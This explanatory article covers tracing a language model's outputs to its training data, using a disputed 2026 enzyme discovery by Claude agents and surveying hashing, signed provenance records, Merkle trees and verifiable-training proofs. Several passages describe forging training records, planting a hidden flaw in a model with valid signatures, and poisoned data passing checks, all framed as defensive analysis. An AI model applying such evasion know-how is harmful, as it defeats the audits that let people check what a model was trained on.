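# Tracing AI Model Outputs to Their Training Data as a Tool for Accountability

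## What tracing an output to its sources can mean

Tracing a language model's output to its training data means identifying which training texts contributed to that output. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company used their work. Researchers who write tests for models want to know whether the questions were already in the training data, and people who oversee AI systems look for the data that caused a harmful behavior. Some methods look up a document in a record, while others run statistical tests on the finished model. These methods establish quite different things, although people use the word "source" for all of them.

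A dispute from the autumn of 2026 shows the difficulty. On September 23 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents, copies of its model Claude that work through a task with software tools, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) says that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on a DNA database. The agents collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and wrote reports on 20 candidate systems. In one of the 20, the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tool, but nobody knows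 yet what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had not published. He had used Claude heavily during that time and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work on purpose, and he said he could not demonstrate that it had. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply to The New York Times. Anthropic said that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts.

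Mestre may have seen the system first, and Anthropic may still never have trained on a word of his. The evidence needed to settle the dispute depends on the exact claim about his drafts, and telling the possible claims apart requires a rough understanding of how text gets into a model.

### How text becomes weights

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text get higher probabilities.

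Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix, such as mathematics or scientific papers. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations, then rewarding the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A document can enter at any stage. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in their research survey, *Tracing the Data Trail*, that a dataset used to pretrain one model may be used to fine-tune another. "Training corpus" here therefore means the data from all stages.

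The probabilities also give a way of measuring how familiar a text is to a model. The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, each taken in the light of the tokens before it:

log p(x₁…xₙ) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A token that the model gives a probability of one half adds −0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds −6.9. The closer the total is to zero, the more probable the passage is under the model. In a text the model has memorized, nearly every token adds a value close to zero.

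Training leaves no index of which texts changed which weights. At each step the software takes a batch of text, works out which small change to the weights would make the model predict that batch better, and adds the change to the weights. After a million steps each weight is its starting value plus a million small changes. Those changes can't be recovered from the total, just as deposits can't be recovered from a bank balance, and each change also depended on all the changes before it. Some passages do survive word for word, but the weights don't have room for most of the text. Hohensinner and colleagues put FineWeb, a public collection of web text, at up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes, and the Kimi K2 model at one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size has about one bit of storage for each token in a collection like FineWeb.

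What a user types at run time does not change the weights. But a company can store conversations and train a later model on them, which was Mestre's worry.

### Five claims about one article

Suppose a local newspaper, the fictional *Tarn Valley Courier*, reports that a chlorine pump at the town waterworks was broken for eleven days and that the water board told nobody. Someone later asks a chatbot about the town's water, and its answer mentions a pump that was out of action for eleven days. The editor says the chatbot got this from the *Courier*. The editor's claim could mean any of five things.

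*Inclusion* is the claim that the article was in the training corpus. It is the simplest of the five claims and implies less than people tend to assume. The model may have been trained on the article only once, among billions of other documents, and be unable to quote a line of it. And if forty other sites rewrote the story, the chatbot might well have answered "eleven days" even if the *Courier*'s page had not been in the corpus.

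*Memorization* means that the model's weights store the article well enough for the model to continue it word for word, or nearly so, when given the first two sentences. Getting the model to output a memorized text is called extraction. Memorization implies that some copy of the text was in the corpus, but not necessarily the *Courier*'s, since a developer can leave out the newspaper's site and still pick the article up from an aggregator. Even if the model memorized the article, its answer about the pump could be based on the forty rewrites instead.

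*Influence* is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Train the model once on the whole corpus and once on the corpus without the article, and compare how probable the two models make the answer:

influence = log p(answer | full corpus) − log p(answer | corpus without the article)

The result can be positive, negative or nearly zero. With forty rewrites in the corpus, it will probably be near zero for each of the forty-one texts individually, even though the model would no longer give the answer if all of them were removed. An article can also influence outputs that share none of its wording. The *Courier*'s story might change what the model says about a broken pump in another town.

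Developers now train many models partly on text that other models wrote, which is an awkward case for this definition. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that proprietary data can pass from one model to another in this way. If the article shaped the first model's writing, it affected the second model without being in that model's corpus, so a search of the corpus would not find it.

With *retrieval*, the article reaches the model as input rather than through the weights. When the question comes in, the chatbot searches the web, fetches the *Courier*'s page and gives it to the model along with the question. The article may have appeared months after training ended. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between training data, which determines the weights, and input that the model receives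 at run time.

The last sense is *resemblance*, which means only that the answer and the article are similar. The water board may have put out a press release with the words "out of action for eleven days", and both the reporter and the model's training data may have taken the phrase from there. The answer would then resemble the article even though the *Courier* had no part in producing it.

Memorization and influence require that the text was in the corpus in some form, while retrieval and resemblance do not. Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. Wührl and colleagues define attribution broadly, as acknowledging that a work was "in some way used" to produce an output, and they mention criticism that the term is overloaded. The broad definition suits their purpose, which is to get creators, users and companies to negotiate over what deserves credit, but it is too loose for working out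 what happened in a particular case.

### What would settle the enzyme dispute

Of the five claims, Mestre has publicly argued mostly for resemblance. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that the match went beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses. His drafts are unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare them with Anthropic's report. Even a perfect match would prove little, because two groups studying the same viral DNA should find the same genes. An arbitrary detail would be much stronger evidence, such as one of his mistakes or his team's private nickname, "jumbotrons", appearing in Claude's report. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

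Retrieval could be checked in the logs of the agents' sessions, which list every file and page they opened. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, reported that the agent which noticed the repeats then compared known families and searched the literature, so the agents did fetch documents. A literature search would not turn up drafts in a private account. In the interview that Sabah published, Mestre said that Claude could reach parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, but that was in his own sessions. Anthropic's agents could have read the same files only if data had leaked from one customer's account to someone else's, and nobody has offered evidence of that.

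Anthropic denied inclusion. Whoever holds the corpus can easily check this by comparing the dates of the drafts with the date data collection ended, and then searching for distinctive strings. "Jumbotron" alone would be a poor search string because it is also a name for stadium screens. The denial covers "user transcripts", and a reader cannot tell whether that includes files that an extension pulled into a conversation. Without a signed record of the training data, outsiders must rely on the company's word.

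Whether training data influenced an output is harder to determine. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue from session transcripts that Claude picked out the system by reading the DNA itself and recognizing the odd repeats. They also link this behavior to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is fair evidence that Claude used a general skill, but it doesn't rule out influence. If training on Mestre's drafts had made the model more likely to treat such a row of repeats as remarkable, the transcript might look much the same.

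Mestre finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than "autonomous discovery" suggests than that the model copied. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Published papers of that kind could legitimately have been in the training corpus. Based on what is public, two groups looking at the same viruses is enough to explain the match, but Anthropic holds all the material that could rule out the alternatives.

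### What an auditor can test

Like most outsiders, Mestre can chat with the model and compare its answers with his own files. The table shows what further access would add. Each row assumes the auditor also has everything in the rows above it.

| The auditor has | What this makes testable | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat access only | Resemblance to any document the auditor already holds. Memorization, by prompting for the text; a long exact match is also good evidence of inclusion, provided that the service did not fetch the text. Retrieval, where the service lists what it fetched. | Influence. Inclusion of most texts that the model does not reproduce. |
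| Log-probabilities | Inclusion, as a statistical estimate. Memorization, from the probability of the passage, without waiting for the model to produce it. | Influence. Certainty about inclusion. |
| Open weights | The same tests without the service's filters and hidden instructions, and with retrieval switched off. Rough influence scores for documents that the auditor supplies. | Whether those documents were in the corpus. |
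| The training corpus | Inclusion, by searching. Resemblance to anything in the corpus. Estimates of influence for the real training examples. | Influence as a measured fact. Whether the corpus on show is the complete one. |
| The training pipeline (code, order of the data, saved intermediate versions) | Influence, by retraining without the example where the cost allows. The stage at which a document entered, and how often. | Retrieval in the live service, which only its run-time logs can confirm. |

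Some of these entries are weaker in practice than they look. A chatbot that fails to recite an article may have a filter that blocks long quotations, so failure at the top level proves little. Some services report log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, but most tests of inclusion need them for text the auditor supplies. Retraining a large model to measure the influence of one document is far too expensive, so researchers rely on estimates or work with small models. Run-time logs are missing from all five levels, so an auditor with the complete training pipeline still could not tell whether an agent had opened a particular file. Some of Mestre's proposals after the dispute addressed this gap. He asked AI companies to keep run-time data clearly apart from training data and to let researchers control, in an auditable way, which connected services an agent may reach.

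### How often a test is wrong

An auditor without access to the training corpus has to infer whether a document was in it from a score, such as one based on the model's log-probabilities. Some training documents score low, and some unused documents score high because they are full of stock phrases that the model predicts easily. The auditor flags every document that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training documents flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused documents flagged.

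If a publisher has 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the corpus, a test with a true-positive rate of 30 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent would flag 30 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. About one in eighteen of the 525 flags would be correct. If half the publisher's articles were in the corpus, six out of seven flags from the same test would be correct. How far to trust a flag therefore depends on how common inclusion was, as well as on the test's two rates.

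Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the first rate against the second at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the test scores a random training document above a random one not used in training, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

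The AUC can be misleading when a test is used to accuse a company of training on a document. A test that scores a tenth of the training documents above every unused document, and cannot distinguish the rest from unused ones, has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is barely better than random guessing, yet the test identifies one training document in ten without any false positives. A test that scores 40 percent of the unused documents below every training document, and cannot distinguish the remaining unused ones from training documents, has a higher AUC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it catches fewer than 2 percent of the training documents. This second test is good at showing that documents were not used but nearly useless for proving that one was. A test meant to prove use should therefore be reported with its true-positive rate at a very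 low false-positive rate.

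## Keeping a verifiable record of the training data

An auditor has to worry about false positives only when they cannot access the training corpus. A developer that kept good records could look the document up. But whoever asked would still have to trust that nobody had edited the records after the complaint, and that the recorded files are the ones the model trained on. People who install software have a similar problem, because they cannot see what went into the finished program. Software engineers have built supply-chain security tools to address this, and some AI developers now use them on models and datasets.

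### From hashes to bills of materials

The developer begins by hashing every file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, usually written as 64 characters. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that hashes are useful because it is very hard to find two files with the same hash, and very hard to work back from a hash to a file that produces it. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret dataset today and show the dataset to a court in three years, and the court can confirm that it is the same dataset. Hashes also protect the developer when a public dataset is only a list of web addresses. An attacker who buys an expired domain can change what the next user downloads from it, but comparing the download with a hash from the time of collection reveals the change.

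Hashing takes time at this scale. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 34 seconds to save the model. Their software hashes on the graphics processor (GPU) instead, which is up to 269 times as fast for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets.

A hash does not show who computed it, and an attacker who replaces a file can also replace the hash published beside it. The developer therefore signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that hash. The signature does not show that the developer told the truth about the file. It also depends on the developer keeping the key secure, because an employee with access to it could sign a model that the company never approved.

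Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, reduces the second problem by eliminating long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a procedure in which the training software logs in to prove its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public list in which nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed. The developer ships the model with a proof that its entry is in the log, so users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired. A company that watches the log will notice if an insider signs a model in its name. In disputes over training data, the log is useful mainly because it dates each entry. A developer that logged its dataset's hash in March cannot remove a complainant's article in June and pass off the new version as the old one.

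These methods protect single files, but a training corpus goes through many steps, such as downloading, filtering, removing duplicates, and splitting into tokens. With the open-source framework in-toto, whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files. A separate plan lists the required steps, their order, and who may perform each one. A checker then confirms that the outputs of one step match the inputs of the next. If someone adds files between filtering and training, the hashes no longer match.

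SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far such a record can be trusted. Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service, rather than the developer's own laptop, to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds separate from one another and to keep the signing key away from the code it is building. The levels come from ordinary software, but *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reports some early use for fine-tuning models.

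The last tool is the bill of materials, an inventory of everything a product contains. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for models and datasets, but few people fill them in. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

### The tools applied to models

The most widely backed of these efforts is OpenSSF Model Signing, from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation whose members include Google and NVIDIA. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer lists all of a model's files with their hashes and signs the whole list once. The list can include datasets, but it doesn't have to. Fields for the sources of the training data were still planned when the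 specification came out in June 2025. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalog this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), although whoever downloads one still has to check the signature by hand. A valid signature proves that the model came from NVIDIA unaltered, but it is not evidence of what the model learned from unless the signed list also covers the training data.

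Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a fuller record that includes the versions and hashes of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the training code, the software environment and the random seeds. They would bind all this to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can attach a clean record to a different file. The paper reports no experiments. The sampling rules are important because developers often use some parts of a dataset several times and skip others. A hash of the whole dataset therefore shows what was available to the model, which may be much more than it was trained on.

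The reliability of a bill of materials depends partly on who fills it in. ALOHA generates one from what a model's uploader wrote on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, so it repeats any omission. AIBoMGen, the platform that Vandendriessche and colleagues built, records the training itself. An engineer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes all inputs and outputs, writes an in-toto record and signs a bill of materials. The record-keeping took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average, whether the training ran for 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

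Those are tiny jobs on a machine with a consumer graphics card. The platform only accepts classification and regression tasks in one framework, TensorFlow, and its makers call it a proof of concept. It also does not evaluate the data, so a well-formed but poisoned dataset gets a valid signature. The main difficulty is that everyone has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency might back such a service. A leading AI company seems unlikely to move its training to one.

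Atlas, from Intel Labs, is designed to remove the need to trust the operator. It uses a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or change them. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside. Atlas hashes each input and compares the hash with the expected value in a transparency log. It then runs the job in the protected environment and signs a record of the result with a key generated there. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back as far as the data preparation.

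Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas in two case studies, fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8 percent in all their tests, and caching cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary. Protection was strongest on the ordinary processor, and supporting GPUs, which perform nearly all the computation in training a large model, was still difficult. The overhead could be quite different for a run on thousands of GPUs. Atlas also requires trusting the chip's maker. Vandendriessche and colleagues point to a history of attacks that leaked secrets from Intel's protected environments, and such attacks are explicitly outside Atlas's scope.

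### A hash tree over four documents

If a developer hashes a whole dataset as one file, an outsider would need the entire dataset to check whether one article was in it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the outsider check a single document while the rest stay secret.

Suppose a training corpus has four documents: a recipe (A), a forum post (B), the *Tarn Valley Courier*'s article about the broken chlorine pump (C) and a repair manual (D). The developer hashes each document, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left. The table uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters. The right-hand column shows the hashes after someone changes "eleven days" to "twelve days" in the article.

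| Hash of | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| B | 77c0 | 77c0 |
| C | 9c4e | d3a8 |
| D | 08d5 | 08d5 |
| A and B joined | e21b | e21b |
| C and D joined | 51f6 | 4e90 |
| Root | b07d | 1c5f |

The developer publishes the root, b07d, before training. When the *Courier*'s editor later asks about the article, the developer sends her two hashes, 08d5 and e21b. She hashes her own copy of the article and gets 9c4e. She joins this with 08d5 and hashes the pair to get 51f6, then joins e21b with 51f6 and hashes that pair to get b07d, the published root. The match shows that the article was in the committed set, because nobody can feasibly construct a false path to the same root. She learns nothing about the other three documents.

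Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Thirty doublings are enough for about 1.07 billion documents, so for a billion documents the developer has to send 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total less than a kilobyte.

But the check requires an exact copy. If the software that cleaned the corpus turned "eleven" into "11", or dropped a photo caption, the editor's copy has a different hash and her path ends at the wrong root. Almost every web page goes through this kind of cleaning before training, so a failed match is only weak evidence that the article wasn't in the corpus. The developer could publish its cleaning software and let her run the article through it first, or hash short overlapping passages instead of whole documents. Either would help, but the check would still miss rewrites and other near-duplicates.

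A plain hash tree also cannot prove that a document is absent without the developer revealing the hashes of all billion documents. The 30 hashes can only show that a document is in the tree. If the developer instead uses a far larger, mostly empty tree with a fixed place for every possible hash, it can prove that the place for the *Courier*'s article is empty. The problem of exact copies then favors the developer, because the proof would still be correct if the corpus contained a version of the article with one word changed.

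### From an answer back to a dataset

If all these tools worked perfectly, the editor could trace the chatbot's answer to a particular version of the model, the model to a dataset, and the article to a place in that dataset. She couldn't show that the article caused the chatbot to write the sentence about the pump, because records of files establish only which files were included. Likewise, if Anthropic had logged the root of a hash tree over Claude's training corpus before it announced the enzyme discovery, Mestre could check whether his exact files were in the corpus, but not whether they had any effect on the agents' reports.

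Often there is not even a record of which model version produced an answer. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that companies can change a model without changing its name, and that mainstream software for running models does not tag each response with the versions of the parts that produced it.

Most people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which someone has rounded the original weights to fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face and found that none came with all the information needed to rebuild the files from the original weights and compare hashes. A signature on the original therefore can't be used to verify the copy. Someone could have altered the model while quantizing it, and that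 person's signature would prove only where the altered copy came from.

### Whether the recorded data produced the weights

A developer could also commit to one dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a hash tree over the list of training documents and a ledger that links it to the finished weights. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has altered the list or the weights, but the paper concedes that these checks do not show that the training was done correctly.

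When a software build is reproducible, the same source code and tools always yield exactly the same file, so anyone can check a program by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai report that over 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, can be rebuilt this way. But training a model twice on the same data normally gives two different sets of weights, partly because of rounding. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it adds the parts can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny at first, but every later step of training builds on them.

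Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a company's training cluster and plants a hidden flaw in the model. The cluster signs its records as usual, so the model comes with valid signatures. An independent party who repeats the training gets different weights, but this isn't evidence of tampering, because the weights would have differed anyway. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signed records of the SLSA and in-toto kind only shift the user's trust from the file to whoever signed the statement about it. When the question is whether a company trained on someone's articles, the signer is usually the company itself.

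Training has been called "inherently non-reproducible", which goes a little too far. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions methods that remove the hardware's randomness so that several parties can run the same job and compare results. But a developer has to set up a run this way from the beginning, and whoever repeats it has to pay for it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked every model by retraining it would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

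Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical remedy is to divide the process. Cleaning data, converting files and quantizing weights can in principle give identical results every time, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training step would then depend on someone's signature. Liu and Tsai found that even quantization is hard to repeat without a complete record of the settings. They tried to rebuild the most popular kind of quantized file for four of the model collections whose publishers had disclosed their inputs, and could not reproduce any by following the published descriptions. They then added two details missing from the descriptions, a compiler setting for how the processor rounds and the exact recipe for each part of the model. With these, seven of eight files were identical to the last bit on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another.

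Cesarano and Monperrus see two possibilities for the training step. Researchers could work out how much repeated runs normally differ, so that a verifier can tell an ordinary difference from a suspicious one. Alternatively, trusted hardware could sign a record of the run, as in Atlas. Cesarano and Monperrus write that neither option yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs.

### Models with several parents

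The same two researchers describe a further difficulty they call the traceability gap. A dependable record should let people trace a model back to everything it came from, and a dataset forward to every model that used it. This is difficult because many models descend from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student derives from both the teacher and the prompts used to question it. Merging averages the weights of several finished models into a new one, without further training. Each of the original models is a parent of the merged model and has its own training corpus.

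If the *Courier*'s article reached the student model only through the teacher model's answers, the editor would have to follow the link to the teacher's record, which may belong to another company or may not exist. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and cites research that found that dependencies among models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

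Tracing a dataset forward to the models trained on it is no easier. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, and recommended that developers withdraw the models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could list those models, because no software linked the dataset to them.

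Cesarano and Monperrus partly blame the formats because they read in-toto and SLSA as designed for steps with a single parent and a repeatable result. That seems too harsh on in-toto, since AIBoMGen's in-toto records already cover both a dataset and a starting model as inputs to one training job. AIBoMGen can't yet link one bill of materials to the next, which its makers leave for future work. Between companies, incentives are a bigger obstacle than formats. Licenses may forbid disclosure, training methods are trade secrets, and admitting what data was used can lead to a lawsuit. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose signed statements that reveal only specific facts about a model's ancestry. They expect that regulators or customers will have to require some of these statements.

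### Replaying parts of the training run

Long before most of these tools were applied to AI, researchers had looked for a check that takes less computation than repeating a whole training run. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, originally to show who had trained a disputed model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested that a public trust lending out training data could use it to confirm that a developer trained on that data and nothing else.

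1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. It also notes which documents came between one checkpoint and the next, and saves the internal state of the training software.
2. The developer hands this record to a verifier.
3. The verifier picks some segments. For each, it loads the first checkpoint, W₁, trains on the listed documents and obtains its own weights, W′.
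4. It compares W′ with the next checkpoint in the record, W₂, and rejects the record if the two are too far apart.

Small differences are unavoidable, so the verifier needs a tolerance. In the version that Choi and colleagues use, the error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved in the segment:

error = ‖W′ − W₂‖ / ½(‖W′ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

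The double bars stand for distance, treating each set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. An error near zero means that training on the listed documents produces weights close to those in the record.

This does not prove that the developer used those documents. At each training step, each weight changes by the average of the changes computed from the examples in the batch. If one example would raise a weight by 3 and another would lower it by 1, the weight rises by 1. Two different examples, one raising it by 2 and the other leaving it unchanged, would have the same effect. Real models have billions of weights, so an exact match is unlikely, but a forger only has to stay within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues report that earlier researchers had forged such records for small networks and used them to support false claims about the training set. Others found that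 a dishonest developer could alter or reorder examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, or pick a supposedly random starting point close to the finished model. With such methods, a company could train on the *Courier*'s article and later produce a record that omits it.

Choi and colleagues responded with a stricter goal, which they call *proof of training data*. The protocol has to hold up even against a cheat who uses more computing power than the original run did. Before training, the developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a small random number and hashes the result to get a seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order, so a forger can no longer search for a convenient substitute batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*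 (2025) also responds to the attacks on proof-of-learning by having the trainer commit to the data before the run.

The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints fit the order. Retraining many segments would be too expensive, so Choi and colleagues make use of a quirk of training: for a while, a model does noticeably better on the documents it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W they compute

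M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

where the loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so lower means less surprising. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then slowly fade. They tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to a billion weights. The jump appeared in the right place, and more clearly in larger models. Checking 1 percent of the documents in each segment costs about 1.3 percent of the original training.

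The method detected two attacks from the earlier literature, one in which a dishonest developer joins two separate training runs and leaves out the early part of the second, and another in which the developer invents the intermediate checkpoints. It could also detect when a developer had secretly skipped even a small part of the declared data. Secret additions are harder to detect because a verifier cannot test a document it does not know about. When the researchers added an undeclared extra 50 percent of web text or 5 percent of program code to one segment, the memorization check missed it. However, the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, so the researchers write that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

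That case matters most to the *Courier*'s editor, who is asking about one article. Two other limits have since become more important. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training, so nobody can commit to the data in advance. The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the weights, which companies guard closely.

### Verifiable training in 2026

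*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes the most practical system so far, a successor to this line of work. Its software runs alongside the training and writes a signed, continuous record of every step. For each step, it stores hashes of the batch of text and of the training software's state, and a compact summary of the weights before and after. It computes the summary by projecting the weights onto a fixed set of directions, which is quick enough to do at every step. A change to the weights that leaves the summary the same has to be spread over many of them, which makes it easier to catch by replaying the step. The software immediately replays a random sample of steps. An outsider can later check the finished record on a single ordinary processor core, without the data or any retraining.

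Liu and Sharma tried this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main test, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory. By replaying only 1 percent of steps, the system caught added, swapped and missing data almost every time, provided there was enough of it to poison a model. They compared it with the memorization check of Choi and colleagues, which did poorly on added data, as its inventors had said it would. The record also stores a type of hash that allows searches for fragments of text, so unlike a plain hash tree, it can show either that a passage was in the training data or that it wasn't.

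Replaying more training steps makes cheating easier to detect but takes more computation. If the software replays a random 1 percent of steps, a developer that cheats in k steps goes undetected with a probability of about 0.99 to the power of k. The chance of getting caught is over 99 percent with 500 bad steps and 63 percent with 100. A single undeclared article used in a single step has about a 1 percent chance of being detected.

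The developer might also tamper with the checking software. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure way of showing that this software ran as intended. The fast version they measured instead runs a scrambled program on the developer's own computers, and they say they assume nobody can extract, alter or imitate it. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built this version for, but a company facing large damages would have much more reason to tamper with the program.

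Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that assumption. They let a developer show that it carried out a given computation on data and weights it had committed to, without revealing either, and anyone can check the proof in seconds or less. Producing the proof is slow, because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a short run of 1,000 steps would keep one GPU busy for 34 to 69 hours, even though this form of fine-tuning takes relatively little computation, since it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another system in their comparison takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. Pretraining would take much longer to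 prove, because it changes all the weights and runs for far longer.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of every training step impractical for large language models with current techniques. This is in dispute, since Liu and Sharma's bibliography lists a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liang and colleagues instead have the developer commit to the finished weights, after which the auditor chooses some texts and the developer proves the model's loss on them. In their benchmarks, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof does not establish how the weights were produced, but it would give an outsider a trustworthy log-probability for any text she chooses, without access to the weights.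 Most statistical tests of inclusion start from that number.

ZkAudit, a design described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), would suit the *Courier*'s editor best. The developer commits to both the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation over the committed data, such as a search for a passage, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. For a large language model, the proof of training incurs the costs that Liang and colleagues describe.

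A developer can produce Liang and colleagues' proof after training is finished. But to tie the weights to their data, the developer generally has to fix the seed and the order of the documents before the run, or write the step-by-step record during it. For most existing models, the evidence about their training data is whatever files and logs the company happened to keep.

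## Getting access to the record

Most developers do not publish their training corpora, so those files and logs stay inside the company. Outsiders can read the summaries that European and Californian law now require, and a regulator may ask for more. They can also sue and search the data during the case, or study a model whose developer has released everything. Only these last two routes let them look up a particular article.

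### What the EU makes developers publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and applies to open models too. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it took effect.

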